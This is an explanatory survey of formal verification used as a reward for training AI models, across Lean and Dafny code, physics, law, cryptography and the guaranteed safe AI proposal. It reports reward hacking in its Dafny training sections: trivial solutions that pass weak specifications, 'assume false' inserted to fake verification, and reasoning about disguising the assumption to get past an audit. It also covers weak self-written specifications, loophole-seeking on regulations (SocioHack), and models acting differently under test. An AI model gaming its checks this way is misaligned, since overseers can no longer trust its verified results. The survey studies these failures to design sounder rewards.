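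The function ignores its input and returns the empty list, which is in order because it has no elements. Requiring the output to have the same elements as the input rules this out. But if this only means that every number in each list must appear in the other, a function can still drop duplicates and turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The full specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, which in Lean is `(mySort l).Perm l`.

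Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, leave most of the proof to an automatic solver. The programmer writes preconditions after `requires` and guarantees about the result, called postconditions, after `ensures`. This Dafny search is adapted from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
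  ensures 0 <= r <= a.Length
  ensures r < a.Length ==> a[r] == x
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < r ==> a[k] != x
{
  r := 0;
  while r < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= r <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < r ==> a[k] != x
  {
    if a[r] == x { return; }
    r := r + 1;
  }
}
```

The method returns the first position of x, or the array's length if x is absent. The proof consists of the two invariants, which must hold before the loop starts and after every pass. If the loop runs to the end, r equals the length, so the second invariant means that x is nowhere in the array. Dafny turns each condition into a logical formula, called a proof obligation, and the solver tries to prove it.

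Without the last `ensures` line, the single instruction `r := a.Length` would also verify, although it never finds anything. A contradictory precondition is worse because it can never hold, like the assumptions of a vacuous theorem, so any code satisfies any guarantee.

### What lean-zip proved

zlib is a C library that many programs use to compress data. De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kim Morrison of Lean FRO had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. Work on a faster version, with a proof that it behaves the same, was still under way. With shorter names, the main theorem is:

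```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem means that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. The size limit comes from the proof, in which Claude capped the number of steps. According to the essay, a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

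The theorem by itself is a weak specification. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only files that `compress` produced, whereas an attacker can send any file. The existing tests and the library's other theorems, such as those on checksums, cover some of these gaps.

In a March 2026 talk, de Moura said of the result, "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher tested the library that April. A Claude agent spent a weekend fuzzing it, which means running it on huge numbers of altered or random inputs to make it fail. The researcher had removed all theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code about 105 million times in 19 hours.

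They found no memory errors in the Lean code of the library itself, but they did find two other bugs:

- The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives trusts the file size stated in the archive. A 156-byte file that claims to contain several exabytes makes the program request that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` tool checks the claim first. No theorem covered this part of the library.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, adds 24 bytes to the size of an array before reserving memory for it. If the size is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum exceeds the largest number the machine can store and wraps around to 23. The program then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read a vast amount of data into them.

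Neither bug makes the theorem false or involves Lean's kernel. The kernel checks a proof about the logical definition of a byte array, while the compiled program uses the runtime's version.

On a favorable reading, verification worked wherever Claude applied it. The researcher calls the lack of memory errors in the library's own code the remarkable result and compares it with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler. That study found no bugs in the verified optimization passes but some in the unverified front end.

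The less favorable reading is that users run the whole program and can lose data or service to a bug in any part of it. The essay argues that "a proof cannot be gamed", but an attacker who can crash the parser with a small file doesn't need to refute the theorem. Both readings fit the facts, but the less favorable one matters more for training, because a model rewarded for proving the round-trip theorem would have earned full reward for this library and had no incentive to fix the parser.

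Engineers can cover part of the gap with tests. Amazon's authorization language Cedar has a verified model in Lean, but its production code is in Rust. According to de Moura, Amazon compares the two on about 100 million random inputs every night.

Proofs themselves have become cheap. In the seL4 project, which verified an operating system kernel, engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format, written in Lean and inspired by lean-zip. The decoder depends on a table of states, and language models proved four facts about the function that builds it, in about 20 minutes:

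1. The table has the right size.
2. Each symbol has the right number of states for its probability.
3. Every step from one state leads to another valid state.
4. For each symbol in use, exactly one of its states leads to any given next state.

A table could satisfy all four of these facts but have its symbols in different positions from those the Zstandard standard prescribes, and so decode real files to nonsense. The theorem also applies only when the function returns a table, so a function that always reports failure would satisfy it. The engineer also used three sample tables from the standard as ordinary tests, which guard against both problems.

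### Training on Dafny's verdicts

General models are already good at proving that code meets a given specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, GPT-5.4 solved 95 percent of 423 Lean programming tasks with up to 50 model calls per task. Experiments that train smaller models show more clearly what models learn from being rewarded for such proofs.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan of MIT used a variant of GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Dafny. The 618 training problems and 265 validation problems were programming exercises, each with a formal specification and an empty method to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the specification or used either of two commands that bypass verification.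 One, `assume false`, has the same effect as adding a false axiom in Lean.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Programs that compile but aren't verified also earn some reward, so between 53 and 58 percent of programs must have passed verification at that point.

Tan then read the model's solutions to five validation problems and found that many were only a line long. In one problem, the specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0, which doesn't solve the exercise. In another, the specification defined a helper function that computes a farm's remaining area as ab − a − b + 1, and the model solved the exercise just by calling that function. Neither program changes the specification, so the check for cheating accepted both. Five problems are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from such solutions.

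Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 Dafny problems for faithfulness, difficulty and how much of the answer the specification gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 problems, which Tan used for a second run with a 7-billion-parameter model. A third run used a 30-billion-parameter model that could try each problem up to four times and read Dafny's error messages between attempts.

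| Run | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems, 7 billion parameters | Average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered problems, 7 billion parameters | Average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered problems, 30 billion parameters, four attempts | Share verified | 0.054 | 0.325 | 0.311 |

The third run differs from the second in model, reward and number of attempts, so the improvement can't be credited to the error messages. In the logs, the messages appear to have helped little within an episode. Of 90 validation episodes that ended in a verified program, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. When the first attempt failed during training, the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty edit more than half the time.

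Filtering removes reward that the model could earn without learning much, but the remaining problems are harder, so more groups contain only failed attempts and give GRPO no training signal.

### Credit for each proof obligation

Ma and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Amazon address this with partial credit. Before training, they count the obligations in each problem's specification and sort them into categories. To compute the partial score, they take the share of obligations in each category that cause no error, then take a weighted average across categories. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety checks, such as array bounds, a weight of 0.5. A program that meets one of two postconditions and all safety checks therefore scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67.

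Because the count is fixed in advance, a model can't raise its score by adding trivial obligations of its own. A separate audit compares the specification with the original and looks for assumed facts. The resulting scores are:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete but honest | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
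| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Contains an assumed fact | −2 or less |

The table below gives the percentage of held-out Dafny problems that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | Proof for given code | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Binary reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Partial credit and audit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

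Partial credit made little difference when the code was given, but a large difference when the model also had to write it. Ma and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same held-out problems, so the results for the trained models are somewhat optimistic. The 93.5 percent also includes help from a second model that repairs proofs. Without that help, the figure is 88.7 percent. The skill partly carried over to Verus, which the model had not seen in training. Its success rate there rose from 17.2 to 36.6 percent.

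The scoring can still rank a wrong program above a right one. In one printed episode, the task was to find two numbers in an array with a given sum. The model's first program used a method that works only on sorted arrays. Its loop ran while i < j, and it also declared i < j as an invariant. After the loop, Dafny therefore assumed that i < j was both true and false, which let it prove every postcondition. Dafny reported that the invariants failed, but these errors apparently didn't count because the specification contains no loops, and the program scored 1.0. The last program in the episode was correct but had an incomplete proof, and it scored 0.67 before the second model completed the proof. A verified program always scores higher than either, but in a group where every attempt fails verification, GRPO would favor the wrong program.

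In another episode, a model assumed what it could not prove. The specification required a whole number z with x < z² < y whenever y − x is greater than 2. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8, since the nearest squares are 4 and 9. The model noted this in a comment and wrote `assume false`, and Dafny reported success. A reward based only on Dafny's verdict would have given it full credit, but the audit reduced the score to −3. In its next turn, the model reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would pass, but ran out of space before submitting anything.

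The same file contained a second method with the postcondition 1 = 2. It verified without any cheating because it called the first method, whose postcondition is impossible to satisfy. The file was a student exercise meant to demonstrate this.

In the Dafny runs with the 35-billion-parameter model, failed audits fell to nearly zero during training. The comparison of specifications is thorough, but the search for assumed facts relies on a list of forbidden commands, so the model could assume a fact without penalty by using a command missing from the list.

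Ma and colleagues also tested whether proofs help with real software. The model had to fix a bug in a Python project and verify a small separate program that captures the intended behavior. With help from the proof-repairing model, training raised the share of small programs that verified from 76.1 to 88.1 percent, and the share of fixes that passed the project's hidden tests from 59.6 to 72.5 percent. The proof covers only the small program, so the fix can still be wrong.

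### When the model writes the specification

A fixed specification limits training to problems that someone has already specified. *Re:Form* (2025) had a model write Dafny specifications for existing code and rewarded it when Dafny confirmed that the code met them. The model learned to write specifications so weak that the code satisfied them trivially.

*SpecRL* (2026) counters this by rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs. For sorting, a test could pair the input [2, 1] with the wrong output []. The specification "the output is in order" accepts this pair, while the full specification rejects it. A specification that rejected every output would also pass such tests, but the code would fail to verify. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), tests likewise exposed weak postconditions in programs that Dafny had verified.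 Both methods depend on someone choosing examples that expose weak specifications.

Verification alone is a poor guide to the quality of a model's specifications. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 Verus programs with specifications written by language models. Of the programs that Verus accepted, only 42.3 percent passed three further checks, for triviality, behavior on examples and equivalence with a reference specification. One accepted specification, for a function that picks the shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow [9].

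Testing on examples rejected 23.6 percent of the accepted programs but missed some errors. Verus could prove only 63.2 percent of the programs that passed equivalent to the reference. Some of the others may still be correct, because failing to prove equivalence doesn't establish a difference.

Two Lean benchmarks also compare a model's specification with a reference. *VERINA* (2025) first has language models try to prove that the two agree, and falls back on tests because those proofs often fail. *CLEVER* (2025) accepts a specification only if it is proved equivalent to a hidden reference. The model's code must then satisfy the reference instead of the model's own specification, so writing a weak specification does not help the model pass. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 of the 161 problems.

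A year later, in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran newer models on CLEVER and found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers accepted all of these findings. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each model wrote at least one suitable specification over several runs.

| Model | Judged valid | Proved equivalent to the reference | Proved equivalent, on the 80 problems with sound references |
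|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 41.6 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2 | 37.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0 | 28.6 | 55.0 |

The models judged which specifications were valid, and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's results, so the figures in the first column may be too high. Claude also had an extra run. But the last column shows that faulty references explain much of the gap. Part of the rest comes from problems whose English description has several reasonable readings, only one of which matches the reference. The equivalence test can also accept bad specifications, because any two self-contradictory specifications are logically equivalent.

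Some specifications are useful even if nobody has confirmed that they are complete. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote specifications and more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems for three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

For training, a faulty reference is more harmful, because it can penalize specifications that are better than the reference. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and judged 36 probably defective. One reference lacked a guarantee, and 11 model-written specifications had failed to match that reference. When the researchers added the guarantee, 10 of the 11 became equivalent to the reference. A reward based on the original reference would have given those 10 specifications no credit, although they included the guarantee that the reference's author had forgotten.

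## Physics, law and the guaranteed safe AI proposal: formal rewards beyond mathematics and code

Proof assistants provide a reliable reward in mathematics because mathematics meets three conditions. Mathematicians largely agree on the axioms. A formal statement and its definitions contain the theorem's whole meaning, so no fact outside the file can make a proved theorem false. Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. Verified code only partly meets the second condition, because a specification can omit things that users need.

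Even in mathematics, the second condition takes work to meet. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examines ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, but the statements contained 218 custom definitions instead of community-reviewed ones. Four weeks later, people still disagreed about whether one of the formalizations meant what OpenAI said it did.

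In most other fields, developers replace the exact check with an approximate one, such as a rubric or a model acting as judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares such approximations with the true reward in a setting built so that the true reward could be computed. In one case the approximate reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test episodes, because the model had learned to pad its output.

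### Physics: deriving a result from a model

Much of theoretical physics consists of mathematical derivations, so it is a natural next field for formal rewards. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeanPhysBench, a set of 200 textbook and competition problems in Lean. The laws of physics summarize experiments and don't follow from definitions, so the problems include the laws they need as assumptions. A supporting library, PhysLib, gives quantities such as length and time different types, so Lean can reject a formula that adds meters to seconds.

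One college problem gives an object's position after t seconds as 3t² − 2t meters and asks for its acceleration and initial velocity. Without the units and intermediate variables, it comes down to this:

```
example (a v₀ : ℝ)
    (h : ∀ t : ℝ, a / 2 * t^2 + v₀ * t = 3 * t^2 - 2 * t) :
    a = 6 ∧ v₀ = -2 := by
  have h1 := h 1
  have h2 := h 2
  constructor <;> linarith
```

The assumption `h` equates the general formula for constant acceleration with the given position. Setting t to 1 and then to 2 gives two linear equations, and `linarith` solves them. Lean checks this algebra, but the physics is in the choice of formula, which the statement already assumes.

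Some statements assume results that a prover could derive. A competition problem about an object moving in a circle assumes two equations for the forces on the object, along with formulas for the friction and the normal force that follow from those equations. A prover can therefore skip a step that a student would have to work out. Li and colleagues took the laws for each problem from a solution written by a language model, which may be why these intermediate results were included. One expert then formalized each problem, and at least two others checked it.

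The table shows the percentage of problems that models solved within 16 attempts, with and without PhysLib.

| Model | Without PhysLib | With PhysLib |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 13.0 |

The general models gained most from the library, though none of the three solved any of the 34 hardest problems. In August 2026 *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reported at most 16.5 percent for small provers, even with tree search. These figures are weak evidence of what the best current models can do, since those models have since reached 100 percent on Vals AI's test of formal proofs.

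Lean's proof check also works as a training reward in physics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysProver*, trained DeepSeek's small V2 prover with GRPO on 5,541 lemmas. About half came from PhysLean, a Lean library for physics, and Claude generated the rest. Of 29,330 statements Claude proposed, 6,971 compiled, and existing provers proved 2,608 of those. Training used the usual binary reward, with an automatic 0 for any proof that contained `sorry`, `admit` or `apply?`.

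Training raised the share of test lemmas solved from 34.0 to 36.4 percent, or six more out of 250. Tree search with the untrained prover did about as well in the August comparison, solving 36.2 percent. The trained model also improved by 1.3 points on miniF2F, which contains no physics, so part of what it learned was probably general skill in Lean.

Lean's verdicts reward only valid proofs of formal statements, although Zhang and colleagues write that these verdicts let the model learn the foundations of physics rigorously. In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) say that a physicist also needs to know whether the formal statement expresses the intended argument and whether its assumptions suit the system under study.

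A proof assistant can check a proof that a particle's kinetic energy, ½mv², is never negative if its mass is positive, but the same proof would work if someone had forgotten the ½. Even with the correct formula, the theorem describes a model that fails near the speed of light, and only experiments can show where the model fails.

Approximations add a risk that is mostly absent from pure mathematics. Physicists often replace sin θ with θ for small angles. If a translator writes this as the assumption sin θ = θ and also assumes that θ is positive, the two assumptions contradict each other, because sin θ is less than θ for every positive θ. Any conclusion about a pendulum then follows from them, and a prover could earn full reward for proving it. The safe version states how large the error can be and accounts for that error throughout the proof, which makes the theorem longer and harder to prove.

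Formalization is still useful for finding errors in derivations. Krippendorf and colleagues cite a widely used 2006 paper whose stability condition for a theory with two Higgs fields turned out to miss edge cases. They want physicists to build on a shared, reviewed library called Physlib (separate from the PhysLib of Li and colleagues), because AI is still worse at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. With reviewed definitions, a training team could use Lean to reward correct derivations across much of theoretical physics, but not to reward a model for proposing a true theory.

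### Company policies and laws

A company writes its own policies, so they can serve as axioms without experimental testing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service based on this idea, called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model translates a policy document into logical variables and rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the same variables, and a solver checks the result against the rules.

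Suppose a policy grants parental leave to full-time employees who have worked at the company for more than 12 months. A solver could then reach three different results:

| Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "You work full-time and have been here 14 months, so you get leave." | Follows from the policy |
| "You work full-time and have been here 14 months, so you don't get leave." | Contradicts the policy |
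| "You have been here 14 months, so you get leave." | Undecided: the employee may work part-time |

*VeriCoT* (2025) applies the same method to a chain of reasoning. It translates each step into logic and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the step follows from what came before. If the step contradicts earlier ones, it reports a contradiction. If the step neither follows from them nor contradicts them, the system searches the source text for supporting premises and labels the step ungrounded if it finds none. It has a separate label for steps it cannot translate.

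AWS advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99 percent. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless and colleagues at AWS, 2025) reports soundness above 99 percent, meaning that the system almost never approves an invalid answer. The system achieves this by translating each answer several times and comparing the translations, but it also withholds approval from some correct answers when their translations disagree.

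That level of soundness may be enough for a chatbot whose answers are usually right, but it may be too low for training, which often starts with a model that gets most answers wrong. Suppose a checker approves 1 percent of invalid answers and half of the valid ones, and only 5 percent of a model's 10,000 answers are valid. The checker approves 250 valid answers and 95 invalid ones, so 28 percent of the rewarded answers are wrong. Training would then favor wording that causes translation errors, as can also happen when reasoning steps are translated.

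Laws are harder to formalize than leave policies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. A translator can add a variable `isVehicle` and the solver will handle it without error, but someone still has to set it to true or false for a bicycle. If a language model sets it, the model decides the disputed part of the case. Words like "reasonable" and "promptly" pose the same problem.

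Laws can also conflict, and lawyers resolve the conflicts with further principles, such as that a specific rule overrides a general one. A logical translation that includes both rules but no such principle is inconsistent wherever they conflict, and a solver can then derive any conclusion from it. Formal rewards therefore suit tax thresholds, deadlines and eligibility rules much better than negligence or fair use.

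### Loopholes in rules that work as written

Even a perfect translation of a rule preserves its loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to find such loopholes. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems: 32 are real regulations with later corrections removed, 20 are invented systems with a planted loophole, and 20 are the invented systems retold in fictional worlds.

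SEC Rule 10b5-1 lets American executives trade their company's shares under a plan they made before they had inside information. Until it was amended in 2022, the rule required no waiting period between adopting a plan and making the first trade. An executive could adopt a plan shortly before bad news and sell almost at once, and the trade would have passed a formal check against the plan.

Training proceeds in rounds:

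1. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of loopholes that are already closed. It writes several strategies in English.
2. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the simulator, matches each strategy to a fixed list of possible actions, works out their effects from a written set of rules, and computes a score. The Qwen model sees neither the list of actions nor the rules for their effects.
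3. A strategy that uses a closed loophole gets a reward of 0. Any other valid strategy gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group.
4. Each successful exploit becomes a new entry on the list of closed loopholes.

Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. On the real regulations, Liu and colleagues compared training against three methods that had the same number of attempts but left the model's parameters unchanged.

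| Method | Known loopholes found | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| One large batch of samples | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Repeated prompting with the list of closed loopholes | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| Evolutionary search over strategies | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |

The untrained model already found more than half of the known loopholes, perhaps because its training data included news reports about them. The list of closed loopholes also gives clues about what kind of strategy scores well. Training added 7.5 percentage points over the best other method, a real but moderate gain.

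The fictional worlds reduce the role of memory. In them, 32.6 percent of the trained model's distinct strategies matched no planted loophole. Liu and colleagues count these strategies as novel, though some may not be loopholes.

The simulator is a language model, so SocioHack does not test a formal verifier directly. Human reviewers accepted 89.8 percent of the simulator's readings of the strategies, and a separate judge that matched strategies to loopholes gave the same answer as people on 93 of 100 pairs. The result still bears on formal rewards because the strategies comply with the rules as written, and a proof assistant with an exact copy of those rules would have accepted them too.

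Closing loopholes one at a time did not stop the model from searching for more. Corrections written by language models often blocked only the simplest form of an exploit, and each new rule redirected the model toward subtler ones. Legislatures face the same cycle, but they have years between amendments, while a training run can go through many rounds in a day. Liu and colleagues see one benefit in that regulators could use such a model to find weaknesses before anyone else does.

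### Auditing cryptographic proofs

Cryptography seems an easier case, since its security proofs are mathematics. A typical proof describes a game between an attacker and the encryption scheme, then shows that any attacker who wins too often could solve a problem that experts believe is hard. Most published proofs of this kind are in English, and some contain errors that nobody notices for years.

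An AI system that looks for software bugs can confirm a finding by making the program crash. Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, argue that no such check exists for flaws in a written proof, because judging one takes expert reasoning about assumptions, games and probability bounds. Their system, A0, instead bases its reward on three documents called books. One guides the search for flaws, one lists the known flaws in each test case, and one explains how to assign credit. When A0 produces a finding the books don't cover, experts judge it and revise the books.

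This makes the grading rules explicit and lets experts correct them, but it doesn't make the reward exact. Reporting a flaw missing from the list may earn nothing until an expert reviews it, and a convincing false alarm may earn credit until someone objects. Expert time therefore limits how fast such a reward can improve.

*ShannonProver* (2026) shows that cryptographers can create an oracle if they formalize their work. It uses EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. Experts write the scheme and its security definition as a formal specification, AI agents search for proofs of the lemmas, and EasyCrypt checks them. This is consistent with what Mai and colleagues say, because EasyCrypt checks a new formal proof, not the published English one. The formal proof spells out steps that the original compresses into a phrase, so failing to complete it doesn't show that the original was wrong.

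*KAPPA* (2026) tries to check the published argument itself in statistics papers. It translates each proof into Lean and gives one of four verdicts on every numbered result. On four sample papers, 17 of 19 verdicts agreed with an answer key. On three published papers that later needed corrections, it found every published error at the step identified in the correction. The same model working alone with Lean also found those errors, but it sometimes proved a narrower statement than the paper's and reported the original as proved. Seven papers are too few to estimate an error rate.

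A correct security proof also covers only the attacker defined in its security game. If the game lets an attacker read messages but not measure how long encryption takes, the proof does not rule out timing attacks. Any formal guarantee about a physical system is likewise limited to what its model includes.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024 by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, sets out an ambitious plan for extending formal checks beyond mathematics and code. It proposes that a powerful AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model,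 or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

A water tank shows how the components fit together. Every minute, a controller can either pump in one unit of water or do nothing, and the drain removes at least half a unit. The level must never exceed 10. A controller that pumps only when the level is at most 9.5 is safe:

```
theorem tank_safe (level pump drain : ℝ)
    (hd : 1/2 ≤ drain) (hl : level ≤ 10)
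    (ctrl : (level ≤ 19/2 ∧ pump = 1) ∨
            (19/2 < level ∧ pump = 0)) :
    level + pump - drain ≤ 10 := by
  rcases ctrl with ⟨h, rfl⟩ | ⟨h, rfl⟩ <;> linarith
```

The world model is the formula for the next level and the assumption about the drain. The specification is the limit of 10, and Lean is the verifier. If the level starts at or below 10, applying the theorem to each minute in turn shows that it stays there.

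The case for the proposal relies on the same asymmetry that makes Lean useful for training: a small checker could verify a controller and a proof even if an untrusted AI system produced both. Testing offers less assurance, partly because a capable system might behave differently when it detects a test.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections that August in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs apply to symbols, and the symbols match the physical world only approximately. The match is worst for the threats that people fear most. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a precise model of the human body, which no one has.

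Dalrymple and colleagues allow an inexact world model. It can include probabilities, or it can allow every outcome within a range, so that the proof holds whichever one occurs. In the tank example, engineers who worry that the drain may clog can assume only that its outflow is zero or more. The controller must then stop pumping at 9.0. Ranges work well for tanks and power grids, whose behavior engineers can bound. For a human body or a financial market, a range wide enough to be safe may be so wide that no useful action passes the check.

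Critics also object that nobody can write down a complete definition of harm. The proposers reply that a safety specification only needs to describe the outcomes a system must avoid, not everything people value. That is a much smaller task, and engineers have already done it for many machines. But a controller that never pumps also satisfies the tank's specification, and the results from SocioHack suggest that optimizing a model for a high score will push it toward harmful actions that a list of forbidden outcomes leaves out.

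The theorem also refers to the true water level, while the controller receives only a sensor reading. If the sensor can read 0.1 too low and the drain can clog, the controller has to stop pumping at a reading of 8.9. Engineers can include such errors in the world model if they know how large the errors can be. Dickson doubts that anyone could measure a complex environment precisely enough, and points out that a proof about a device's design doesn't show that the installed device matches it or that nobody has tampered with the device.

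One reply is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simple, safe backup when observations differ from the world model's predictions. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), also propose hardware that detects tampering and disables itself. These measures help most where a safe backup exists. For example, an operator can safely turn off a pump at any moment, but not the engines of an aircraft in flight.

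Using such a guarantee as a training reward would depend more on the world model's accuracy than using it to check a finished design. Suppose a model earns reward for keeping the tank as full as a valid proof allows. It will learn to pump whenever the level is 9.5 or less. If the drain then clogs with the level at 9.5, the next minute of pumping brings the water to 10.5. A controller that stopped pumping at 8 would have survived the same fault, but the reward would have trained the model not to leave that margin.
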